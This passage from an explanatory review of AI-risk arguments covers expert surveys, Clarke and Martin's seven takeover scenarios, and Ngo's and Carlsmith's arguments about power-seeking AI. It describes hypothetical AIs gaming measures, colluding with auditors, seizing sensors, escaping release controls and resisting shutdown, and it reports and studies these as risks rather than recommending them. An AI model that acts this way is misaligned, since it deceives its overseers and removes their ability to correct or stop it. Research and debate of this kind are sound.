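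The definition of a catastrophe due to AI was also broad, including any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader observed that this would include a nuclear war in 2050, in a world without AGI, if an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. The organizers had meant to include such cases but admitted they should have made this clear. Another reader objected that the definition combined the dangers of using too much AI and too little, which call for opposite responses.

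Everyone invited already worked on AI safety or governance, so the answers can't show how plausible the scenarios would seem to a skeptic. Respondents also skipped any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This kept out uninformed guesses but may have raised some of the averages, because people who spend a long time on a scenario tend to take it seriously. According to Alexander, respondents who worked on policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while those who worked on technology gave more to alignment failures. The difference was roughly between 10% and 15%. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) counted only two surveys of safety and governance experts on the risks of advanced AI, compared with six of AI experts in general, so there were few surveys to check the results against.

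One reader asked whether people who considered one scenario likely also favored certain others. The organizers found only weak correlations. These do not show that researchers see the scenarios as unrelated, because shares of a fixed total cannot all rise together. If six shares always add up to 100% and vary equally, the average correlation between two of them must be −0.2, whatever people believe about how the scenarios are connected.

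Clarke said the results deserved more skepticism because the team had not announced in advance how it would analyze the data. The team looked for patterns after the answers came in, and had to rewrite its conclusions when reviewers found flaws in the first version. The main finding, that researchers disagreed and were unsure, doesn't depend much on the choice of analysis, but finer comparisons might. One reader calculated from the results that work on cooperation was only half as important as work on the hardest version of alignment. The organizers doubted this, partly because better cooperation could make both war and misaligned AI less likely.

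The survey also asked which arguments motivated people to work on AI safety, and divided the arguments into "general" and "specific" ones. Some respondents disagreed with the distinction and others did not understand it, so the team could not draw clear conclusions. Clarke suspected that people's reasons were too individual to sort this way, and thought that more open questions or a series of interviews might have worked better. A commenter with experience of running surveys agreed that interviews had advantages, but warned that open questions tire people and can make their answers to the other questions worse.

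### Seven stories of takeover

By the time the survey results appeared, Christiano and Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, had published new stories about how AI might take control. In September 2021 Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven scenarios in a pair of posts, which Martin introduced in *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios*. They defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. This definition excludes the survey's war and misuse scenarios.

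Clarke and Martin found that three features were enough to distinguish the seven scenarios: whether capability jumps suddenly, whether one AI or many take over, and how the AIs are misaligned. Misalignment is outer if developers train for the wrong thing, and inner if the AI learns a goal other than the one it was trained for. They then looked for less explicit assumptions in the scenarios, including how much power the AIs would need and how well people could fix misbehavior with small corrections, or patches.

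| Scenario | Speed | AIs in control | Misalignment | Power the AIs need | How well patches work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (the classic case) | Fast | One | Outer or inner | Enough to win from almost nothing | Irrelevant, as there is no time |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Fast | Many | Outer | Enough to win from a strong position | Perhaps fairly well, but there is little time |
| Measurement (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Outer | None, as people hand over control | Moderately |
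| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Outer | Enough to win from a strong position | Less well than in the measurement scenario |
| Production web (Critch) | Slow | Many | Outer, more severe | Enough to win from a strong position | Well enough at first |
| Influence-seeking (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Inner | Enough to win once a crisis has weakened society | Poorly |
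| Soft takeoff (Daniel Kokotajlo) | Slow | One | Outer or inner | Enough to win with the resources of the leading project | Too poorly to fix the leading AI in time |

The brain in a box scenario and Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story" rest on very different assumptions. The inner-misaligned version of the brain in a box follows the classic case, except that the AI picks up its goal by accident, for instance because gaining influence helped it do well in training. The developer releases the AI, or it escapes or talks someone into releasing it. It then has to defeat all opposition, starting with no factories, money or weapons.

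In this scenario, people make only one or two important decisions: to build the AI and perhaps to release it. Nearly everything else depends on technical claims about how fast the AI improves and how much a very intelligent system could achieve if it started with no resources. It would probably need to be very good at persuasion and hacking, because people own everything it would have to use.

Christiano's story unfolds over years:

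1. Many companies and governments use AIs trained to produce results that look good to human judges.
2. Some AIs learn to cheat. A factory colludes with its auditors, for example, and reports excellent earnings that do not exist.
3. People respond by adding sensors and punishing collusion, and the visible problems go away.
4. As the AIs become more capable, controlling what people see becomes easier than making the world good.
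5. The AIs take over the sensors, and kill or disempower anyone who might interfere.

By the last step the AIs already run much of the economy, so they need less ability than the brain in a box. The difficult claims are now about people, who must keep using the technology despite repeated warnings. Clarke and Martin described these social assumptions as replacing the assumption of very fast progress. This partly answers Adamczewski's question about what replaces the discontinuity, but it also gives skeptics new assumptions to dispute.

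They offered several reasons why people might carry on. AI would be very profitable and militarily useful, the companies that gained from it could weaken regulation, and the AIs might appear to behave well until it was too late. Whether these reasons are enough depends on which precedent fits better. States have not used nuclear weapons in every war where they might have gained an advantage, so governments may refuse to deploy an obviously dangerous AI. But the world kept burning fossil fuels for decades after the first credible warnings about the climate. The nuclear precedent is more relevant if harm follows quickly and falls on whoever caused it, and the climate precedent if the profits come early and the harm falls on other people later.

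If patches work reliably, there is no catastrophe. If they hardly work at all, early accidents may be bad enough that governments stop, unless the AIs hide their aims. The slow scenarios are most plausible when patches fix the visible faults but not the hidden ones, so people remain confident in systems that are still flawed.

Clarke and Martin also ordered three of the slow stories by the quality of the measures used to judge AIs. In the measurement scenario, the measures are so rich that the world looks fairly good for a long time, and Clarke and Martin guessed there was an even chance that the AIs would leave some humans alone. The measures in "Another (outer) alignment failure story" are easier to game, so the AIs take control earlier. In the production web, companies train AIs simply to maximize output, which eventually uses up the drinking water and oxygen that people need. Worse measures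 make the outcome worse, but they also cause more accidents along the way, which give people more reason to intervene, so a scenario with worse measures has to assume a weaker response.

Clarke and Martin's ratings are rough. One post says competitive pressure probably has to be stronger in "Another (outer) alignment failure story" than in the measurement scenario, to explain why people ignore the accidents. The other says it is weaker, since people put so much effort into repairs. Both readings make sense, because neither story specifies how strong the pressure is. Clarke and Martin warned that they were interpreting other people's scenarios and could be wrong.

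Varying the assumptions let them invent new stories, much as Sotala had done by recombining parts of the classic one. In "Automated War", AIs control armies of drones and faithfully pursue their operators' goals, but they are bad at predicting one another and at judging their own chances of winning. This leads to arms races, then destructive wars that nobody can stop. The example falls between the survey's categories because the AIs cause a war through a defect largely unrelated to any one AI's goals.

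All seven original scenarios involve highly capable agents, and all end badly because Clarke and Martin chose stories of takeover. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often AI would go well. When a reader suggested that people could control AIs by withholding resources from any that misbehaved, the reply was that this might keep working.

### Sorting by dimensions

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applied a similar method to a wider range of dangers. It describes six risks along seven dimensions: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, whether humans or AIs cause the harm, how many agents take part, whether the causes form a simple chain, whether the harm reaches outsiders, and whether it follows directly or as a side effect of some earlier change.

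Two of the six are forms of losing control. Sudden loss of control involves a single competent AI and a simple chain of causes, while gradual loss of control involves many agents whose effects combine. Chin compares the sudden kind to the 1973 coup in Chile, when the armed forces overthrew an elected government that could do little to stop them. Chin compares the gradual kind to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost a trillion dollars from the US stock market within minutes, after traders had spent years handing decisions to algorithms.

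The dimensions are meant to help people choose remedies. Developers may be able to prevent a sudden loss of control by stopping work on an AI that is close to a dangerous level of ability. Stopping work would be a much less attractive way to prevent a gradual loss of control, in which useful AIs take over so much work that people can no longer earn a living. Most of the effort in that case would have to go into managing how society uses AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

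Some of the labels are hard to accept. Chin defines a risk as "internalized" if it falls mainly on those directly involved, and applies this label to biological weapons and to an AI that causes human extinction, though both would kill many people who had nothing to do with AI. The paper assigns no probabilities, so it can't show which risks matter most.

### Why experts disagree

Later surveys have asked about beliefs that might explain people's estimates. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field used a language model to find the main objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, turned those objections into nine statements, and asked respondents how far they agreed with each.

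The answers formed two loose clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

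Many experts also held views from both sides. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements.

Field found that the least worried people knew least about AI safety concepts, and suggested that explaining these concepts should come first. The survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The familiarity figures are also inconsistent. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so 37% knew at least a little about it.

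The most informative comparison is between professions. These are average ratings from 1, for strong disagreement, to 5, for strong agreement:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
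| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Other people generally overstate catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups differed little on whether AIs will develop drives of their own, which many writers treat as the central dispute. They differed much more on how soon AGI might arrive and whether people could switch it off. An argument aimed at the average academic in this sample would therefore do better to explain why people might be unable to switch an AGI off than to insist that AIs will develop drives.

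The column for safety researchers comes from very few people. Field recruited most of them through a single fellowship program, and they made up about 9% of the sample. Their average on each of the nine statements is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, compared with 56% in the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, and Field's participants may have been unusually interested in the subject.

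## Attempts to state one core argument instead of a list, 2020 to 2021

Some time after publishing his list of six arguments, Ngo added a note saying that his views had shifted significantly. He now saw the arguments from maximizers, target loading and prosaic alignment, and the strong version of the argument from large impacts, as facets of a single "second species" argument. He also no longer really thought of the human safety problem as an AI safety problem.

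That leaves the second species argument, misuse, and the weak version of the argument from large impacts. The weak version gives a reason to study AI but does not describe a particular harm, so the shortened list contains two kinds of danger: AIs that work against people, and obedient AIs that people use badly or carelessly.

In September 2020, Ngo set out the merged argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), a report of about 15,000 words. He was dissatisfied with the existing arguments because the early ones were less relevant to modern machine learning and the later ones were scattered and brief. He had planned to summarize other people's views but ended up mostly presenting his own.

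### The second species argument

Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually become better than people at the kinds of tasks that keep people in control. If the AIs don't want to obey, humanity might become the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future.

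Ngo found this version plausible but vague, so he divided it into four premises. He claimed that without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human goals.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

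Ngo used "intelligence" to mean the ability to use general cognitive skills to understand the world, including in tasks a system has had little specific training for. One objection to the first premise is that intelligence has too many dimensions for anything to be "more intelligent" than a human. Filan (2022) raised this question in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, and Ngo mentioned a parody paper that makes the same argument about size. Height, weight and width differ, but it still makes sense to talk about machines that are bigger than people.

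Ngo's main reason for accepting the premise was that neural networks had kept improving for about 70 years as researchers gave them more computing power, with relatively few big changes to the algorithms. Within decades, developers might be able to use as much computing power as all human brains combined. Anyone confident that the networks would still fall short needs a specific reason. To illustrate what greater intelligence could do, he imagined 10,000 of the best scientists thinking 1,000 times faster. They could do 500 years of thinking in six months, although they would have trouble running real-world experiments at that speed.

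The second premise takes up a section of *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo distinguished three ways AIs might end up with power: they might want it as a means to some other goal, want it for its own sake, or get it without trying, for instance because people hand it to them. He focused mostly on the first. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis supports that possibility, but only for agents whose goals are large-scale enough that power would help achieve them, and who will pursue power even when this leads to extreme outcomes.

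Ngo did not think utility functions could show which systems are like this, because some utility function fits practically any behavior. He proposed six traits instead, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and affects it;
- planning, or considering many possible courses of action, including long ones;
- consequentialism, or choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes;
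- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future;
- coherence, or working as a whole toward the plan it judges best;
- flexibility, or changing the plan when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of the six traits of agency. A satellite navigation program has a little consequentialism, since it sends drivers around traffic jams. Ngo could imagine language models that answer questions no human can and still have none of the traits. He suspected that agency develops only through training that selects for it, rather than appearing once a system is intelligent enough. Tasks that people find intellectually hard are often easy for machines, so an AI scientist might be easier to build than an AI with desires.

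There are also reasons to expect AIs to be agents. Humans developed general intelligence by pursuing goals in an open-ended environment, and training AIs in similar environments would reward long-term planning. Companies would probably prefer agents too, because an AI that can work out how to do a job by itself is more useful. Developers can't train an AI chief executive on decades of real decisions, so they would want goals learned in small environments to carry over to larger ones.

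It is less clear whether goals would carry over in a dangerous way. In a discussion below that section, Ngo gave the example of someone who wants a coffee. Ordering ten would make it more certain that at least one arrives, but most people never consider this, because they are not trying to maximize the probability of having a coffee. Similarly, an AI rewarded for solving mathematics problems might learn to solve them by thinking, or by any means possible, including taking over more computers. The same rewards fit both goals if the AI never had a chance to take over a computer in training.

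Ngo supported the third premise by arguing that human desires are complex and that the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. He advised developers to treat the training objective as a tool for shaping an AI's motivations, not as a description of what they want. An AI is more likely to learn the wrong goal if seeking resources or influence helps in training and is simpler to learn than the intended goal.

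Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent it is, how tightly people restrict it, and how well people cooperate. Misaligned AIs might also cooperate, and they could prove their trustworthiness in a way humans can't, by sending one another copies of themselves to inspect. Ngo hoped people could keep control by using transparent systems in restricted settings until they had aligned AIs that were better than humans at safety and governance research.

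In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranked his confidence in the premises, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true. He was most confident in the first, followed by the fourth, the third and the second. He worried that his arguments about goals relied too much on comparing AIs with people, but it was not clear how else to reason about them. Humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive as well as intelligence. Anyone arguing from human history therefore has to explain why AIs would have a comparable drive, and this was the point Ngo was least sure about.

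Ngo nevertheless thought people could disagree about the premises and agree about what to do. He borrowed an analogy from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within the next century. People might doubt that the message is real or that the aliens are hostile, but they should still prepare. Ngo warned against using this reasoning to make AI safety a major priority if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%, because he thought there would then probably be some basic confusion in the arguments to clear up before anyone could usefully work on the problem.

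### What merging shows and hides

Stating one argument makes it easier to see what each of the older ones was missing.

| Entry on the 2019 list | Premises it concentrated on | What the merged argument changes or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizers | All four | Replaces utility functions with degrees of agency, and treats a sudden jump as only one factor in whether AIs gain control |
| Target loading | The third | Gives reasons to think AIs would have the power to act on the wrong goals |
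| Prosaic alignment | The third and fourth | Gives reasons to think AIs would have large-scale goals of their own |
| Large impacts, strong version | The first and fourth | Explains why more intelligent AIs would want something different from people |

Someone who doubts that AIs will be agents can now see that this doubt weakens all four entries. When the entries were separate, readers could easily refute one and think the others were unaffected, or count the same assumption several times as independent support.

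The prosaic argument does not fit completely into the second species argument, however. In Christiano's measurement scenario, people gradually lose influence even if no AI seeks power, so a reader who rejects the second premise can still worry about it. Ngo classed this scenario as a harmful structural change, outside the second species argument, and was inclined to give such changes little credence until someone had examined them more thoroughly.

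The third premise also covers both outer and inner misalignment, which may need different solutions. Better feedback might fix outer misalignment, but better feedback on the same cases might do nothing for inner misalignment. Developers would then need some way to examine what the AI had learned or to test it in very different conditions. Ngo discussed the distinction, but the four premises leave it out.

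The premises also leave open whether one AI takes control or many do. Ngo told Filan that training adjusts all the parts of a single network to work together, which is probably more efficient than combining separate systems. But copying a finished network takes few resources, so one AGI would soon become many. He thought this made little difference to alignment, because the copies will be as aligned as the original. He recommended solving the problem for a single system first, without relying on interactions between AIs to make things go well.

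This is convincing for copies of one AI but less so for AIs from rival companies, which could come into conflict even if each obeys its owner. *AGI safety from first principles* also allows that a group of specialized AIs could be much more agentic than any of its members. Many individual humans each tried to extend their own influence a little, and together they took over the world without a plan. If AIs could do the same, the conclusion could be true even if the second premise were false of every individual AI.

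Ngo later thought that his report and Carlsmith's had mostly presented the case for expecting misaligned goals as abstract principles. His 2022 follow-up, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, tried to connect that case to how developers train AI.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy released *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021. He considered Ngo's the closest existing analysis to his own, but he gave a probability for every premise and used 2070 as his cutoff date, which he and many readers could expect to live to see.

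He called the comparison between species suggestive but "far from airtight". A more intelligent species does not always control a less intelligent one. Elephants do not control beetles, for example. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI.

Carlsmith relied instead on the usefulness of power to agents with goals. A nuclear accident can do terrible damage, but the contamination is not trying to spread or to stop anyone from cleaning it up. An AI that seeks power would be. He limited the argument to AIs with three properties:

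- They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using models of the world.
- Those models show reasonably accurately what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power.

He called these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true, and the last column shows the product of the probabilities up to that row.

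| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause great damage | 65% | 14% |
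| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and called it highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Doubling the total does not require a dramatic change of mind about any one premise. If the first five probabilities rose to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, for example, the product would be just over 10%. (These are not Carlsmith's revised figures.)

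Carlsmith most doubted that alignment is much harder than building something that merely looks safe, and that people would fail to stop the damage from spreading. Ngo was least sure that AIs would be agents with large-scale goals. The two arguments have similar conclusions, but evidence that developers were building powerful agents would remove much more of Ngo's uncertainty than of Carlsmith's.

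Carlsmith's estimate leaves out much of the danger from AI, including misuse, other routes to catastrophe, and anything that happens after 2070. He also did not ask what people could do about the risk or whether their effort would achieve more elsewhere, so someone could accept all six premises without concluding that AI safety deserves priority.

### Why a long chain can give too low a number

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. The objection is that people do this badly, and their errors tend to lower the result. Yudkowsky has called this the multiple-stage fallacy.

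One cause is that people avoid extreme answers. Suppose an argument has ten premises, and each should be given a probability of 95%. The product is about 60%. Someone who is reluctant to go above 80%, and so gives each premise 80%, gets about 11%, even though no single answer looks unreasonable.

People may also forget to update their probabilities as they go down the list. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard. Three steps toward disaster are each 90% likely if it is hard and 10% likely if it is easy. Each step considered separately is 50% likely, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the second step is 82% likely and the third, after the first two, is 89% likely. The correct product is about 36%, almost three times as high.

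A third problem is that a catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith's third premise is that alignment is *much* harder than building something that looks safe. If it were only slightly harder, a careless company might still release a dangerous system. On his figures, there is a 31% chance that the first two premises are true and the third is false. If even a tenth of those cases ended in catastrophe, this would add about three percentage points to his 5% estimate of the risk.

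None of this shows that Carlsmith's estimate was too low. Dividing an argument into steps can also expose a weak premise that people had overlooked, and leaving out a necessary step makes the estimate too high. Carlsmith included an appendix on the dangers of multi-step arguments. A sensible check is to estimate the same risk again with fewer, broader premises, because if the two estimates differ greatly, at least one of them is wrong.

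### Cataloguing the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses only two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper then lists the main ways one of these premises could be false, which it calls survival stories.

| Survival story | Premise that fails | Main difficulty | What it recommends |
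|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | First | Recent progress, and the talent and money going into AI | Very little |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | First | The whole world has to agree, although everyone wants the benefits | Using AI accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment: powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Second | Resources are scarce, and AIs may object to human plans to control them | Cooperating with AIs, so that they are content to coexist |
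| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs | Second | More powerful AIs need more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits | Preventing accidents and monitoring AIs |

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, which makes the difficulty with oversight especially serious. If the safeguards had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of surviving 3,000 years would be about 5%.

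They compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, a common model of accident prevention. A disaster gets through only if the holes in every slice line up, so humanity needs only one of the stories to come true. If each story independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is about 66%.

This calculation also multiplies four probabilities, so it can go wrong in the same way as Carlsmith's. The safeguards probably aren't independent. Intense competition between countries, for example, would make a ban less likely and leave less time for alignment and oversight. Treating the safeguards' failures as unrelated would understate the risk.

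Many of the survival stories contradict one of Carlsmith's premises. A technical plateau makes the first false, an easy solution to alignment makes the third false, and successful oversight could make the fourth or fifth false. The main change is that skeptics are also expected to defend their view. Readers can dismiss a story of destruction as speculative, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that skeptics rely on stories about the future too.

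That is a fair demand, though a skeptic can give some probability to each story instead of choosing one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these stories to rule out any significant risk. How confident the optimist must be depends on how much risk counts as significant. With four independent safeguards, each needs only a 68% chance of working to bring the risk down to 1%, which is not extreme confidence. Bringing it down to one in a million would require about 97% for each.

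The three works also warn about different outcomes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AIs hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Ngo's fourth premise would be true in that future, and Carlsmith would very probably call it an existential catastrophe if the AIs had seized power against people's wishes.

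## Whether separating the arguments strengthened or weakened the case

The catalogues differ in which arguments they include and how they divide them. This table compares the six main catalogues. It leaves out Ngo's and Carlsmith's single arguments, which concern only misaligned AI.

| Catalogue | Misaligned superintelligence | Misalignment in ordinary machine learning | Misuse | Structural risk | Moral or philosophical error |
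|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's six arguments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly as competition in the prosaic argument | In part |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe's three perspectives | Under "accident" | Under "accident" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adamczewski's groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as war and competition | No |
| Cottier and Shah's diagram | Yes | Yes | No | Barely, as creeping failure | No |
| The survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Yes | Yes, as two scenarios | Yes | In part, as war | Only under "other scenarios" |
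| Clarke and Martin's takeover scenarios | Yes | Yes | No | Only as pressure to keep using flawed AI | No |

Every catalogue covers misaligned AI in some form. Only Ngo's has a separate entry for moral error, and even that entry is about people who can't be trusted with power.

The share of entries about misalignment varies widely between catalogues. Misalignment falls under one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's three perspectives, but accounts for two of the five risks in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, three of the survey's five named scenarios and all seven takeover stories. These shares depend on what each author wanted to compare, so they don't show how much of the danger comes from misalignment.

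The catalogues differ most in where they place competition. Ngo makes it a premise of one argument, Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat it as a cause of many harms, and Adamczewski lists the erosion of values by competition as a harm in itself. For Clarke and Martin, it helps explain why people keep using AIs that have already misbehaved. A company that releases an unsafe system to beat a rival could therefore appear in most of the catalogues under different names, so readers can't simply add up probabilities from the six lists. The dispute between Krueger and Shah about the word "accident" was partly about how to classify such a case.

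### When separate routes add up

Carlsmith's estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* falls with each premise he adds, because all six have to be true. Adding a separate argument raises the overall estimate instead, because any one route is enough for a catastrophe.

Three independent routes that each have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe give a total of 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, as in the invented example about Sotala's scenarios. But the routes may all need the same premise. If the premise has probability *q*, and each route has probability *r* once the premise is true, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

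*q* × (1 − (1 − *r*)³).

The table keeps each route at 10% overall and changes only how much they share.

| Probability of the shared premise | Each route, if the premise is true | Each route overall | At least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (in effect, independent routes) | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 17.5% |
| 10% (one route described three ways) | 100% | 10% | 10% |

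In the second row, sharing a premise hardly reduces the total but makes it much more sensitive to a single discovery. If someone refutes one of three independent routes, the risk falls from 27% to 19%. If someone refutes the shared premise, the risk falls from 24% to zero, and if someone proves it, the risk rises to 49%.

Some shared premises are easy to miss because nobody in the field disputes them. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* leaves out several premises for this reason, including that people will use AI where a mistake could be catastrophic. Most arguments about accidents depend on that premise. If governments and companies kept AI away from weapons, power grids and other critical systems, several hypotheses that look unrelated in the diagram would become less worrying at the same time.

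Separating the arguments can raise a careful person's estimate of the total risk. Carlsmith's original figure of about 5% covers only power-seeking AI by 2070. Someone who accepts it and assigns an independent 5% to misuse, war and everything else has a total of 9.75%. However, someone who had counted the maximizer, target loading and prosaic arguments as three independent dangers should lower their estimate on learning how much they overlap.

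David Moss, a commenter on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, did not find it suspicious that so many arguments lead to one conclusion. He thought the conclusion might be overdetermined, meaning that several lines of evidence would each be enough to support it. He added that any powerful agent typically threatens people in more than one way, so people would naturally mention several of these threats. That is plausible, but all those threats depend on there being a powerful agent, so they belong in one of the lower rows of the table.

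### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Ngo gave a historical reason for not being too surprised by the variety, and credited the idea to Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have given at least four reasons to worry about them:

- someone might use the weapons deliberately;
- someone might set them off by accident;
- they might cause a much larger chain reaction than anyone expected;
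- they might destabilize politics, either within countries or between them.

Ngo thought that if there had been an active movement against nuclear weapons in the 1930s or early 1940s, its members might have had motives as varied as those of AI safety advocates in 2019. Some of their reasons would probably have been credible at the time but seem silly in hindsight, though their overall concern would still have been reasonable.

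The nuclear worries also called for different kinds of work. Physicists could calculate how far a chain reaction would spread, engineers could make weapons harder to set off by accident, and diplomats could negotiate over their use. A physicist who disproved the third worry would have done nothing about the other three.

The comparison is limited as evidence about AI, though, because Ngo chose a technology that everyone now knows to be dangerous. A fairer test would include technologies that people feared for several reasons but turned out mostly harmless, because a long list of fears is good evidence only if dangerous technologies attract longer lists than safe ones do. Physicists could also investigate the premise that the four worries shared, that a small amount of material could release an enormous amount of energy. The matching premise for AI, that machines will become capable enough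 to threaten humanity, was much harder to check in 2019.

Someone could have held all the reasons in the nuclear example at once, so it addresses the complaint that there are too many arguments. Its more basic limit is that it does not address Ngo's other worry, that the arguments had changed.

### Keeping a conclusion after changing the reasons

In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo treated the growing number of arguments as weak evidence *against* their quality. He accepted that a statement with more arguments behind it is generally more likely to be true, but weak arguments are easy to make up, and a single strong one can outweigh all of them. If people in a field keep their conclusions while their reasons change, he wrote, this is a warning sign of motivated cognition, which means reasoning toward a conclusion they already want to reach. He thought the problem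 was worse when the belief was socially important, and when nobody was clear about which assumptions the arguments shared.

Dai considered this unfair to the people who had started the field. He said many of the supposedly new arguments had come up in early discussions, but later writers had not stated them clearly or had put less emphasis on them. He gave three examples:

- Yudkowsky's proposal for "coherent extrapolated volition" would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Dai saw this as a clear response to human safety problems.
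- Before that, Yudkowsky had written about a "SysOp Scenario", in which an AI would in effect replace the laws of physics with different rules. One purpose was to remove vulnerabilities that exist in the real world, which is also a concern of the misuse argument.
- Early writers wanted a "singleton", a single power in control of the world. They expected one AI to pull ahead of the rest, but Dai and others also feared that competition among many powers would make a bad outcome unavoidable, much as in the prosaic argument.

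Ngo apologized if the remark had seemed aimed at particular people, and changed "your conclusions" to the conclusions of a field. Warning that he was a newcomer and might be wrong, he said he thought people had come to worry more about target loading over the previous decade. He also thought they talked less about self-improvement and more about what would happen as hardware scaled up, and that more of them expected a slow takeoff. In his view, they now considered the prosaic problem more important and easier to work on, and critics had challenged the claim that an AGI would pursue long-term goals without limit.

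He offered three possible explanations, which could all be partly true:

- The original proponents had not changed their minds, but their arguments had attracted new people who came to disagree with them and developed other views.
- Some of the original proponents had changed their minds significantly.
- Other people had misinterpreted the original proponents, or the proponents had overemphasized some of their beliefs, so only the emphasis had changed.

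Ngo did not think any of these reflected badly on anyone, since nobody should expect to get everything right the first time. But he thought the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. In the first case, someone who rejects the argument that brought them into the field may stay because they have found a better one, or because their career and friends are now there.

Another commenter preferred the third explanation, arguing that the success of AI systems at narrow tasks had made it easier to believe that people could build a superintelligence piece by piece. On this view, if taking over the world requires 5 mental abilities instead of 500, the argument no longer needs the premise that the machine gets them by improving itself.

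Garfinkel was more troubled. He remembered that a few years earlier, many people who gave priority to the long-term future had felt very strongly that AI risk was by far the most urgent problem. He thought they had gone wrong somewhere in forming that view, though he was not sure where. Someone who remembered the period differently replied that people had deferred too much to others' opinions. This person thought the range of concerns had grown partly because Dafoe and others had raised new ones, and partly because Christiano and others had explained in public what they had perhaps always believed.

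Moss considered it concerning when someone believes a claim for one reason, learns that the reason is weak, and immediately cites another, but much less concerning when they move to a closely related reason because they understand the subject better. For example, a person might stop thinking that the main problem is describing human values and start thinking that it is getting a machine to pursue them. Ngo agreed that this described some of the changes, but not all of them. Newer researchers considered an intelligence explosion less likely, even though it had been a key part of the original argument.

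### How much the change should count

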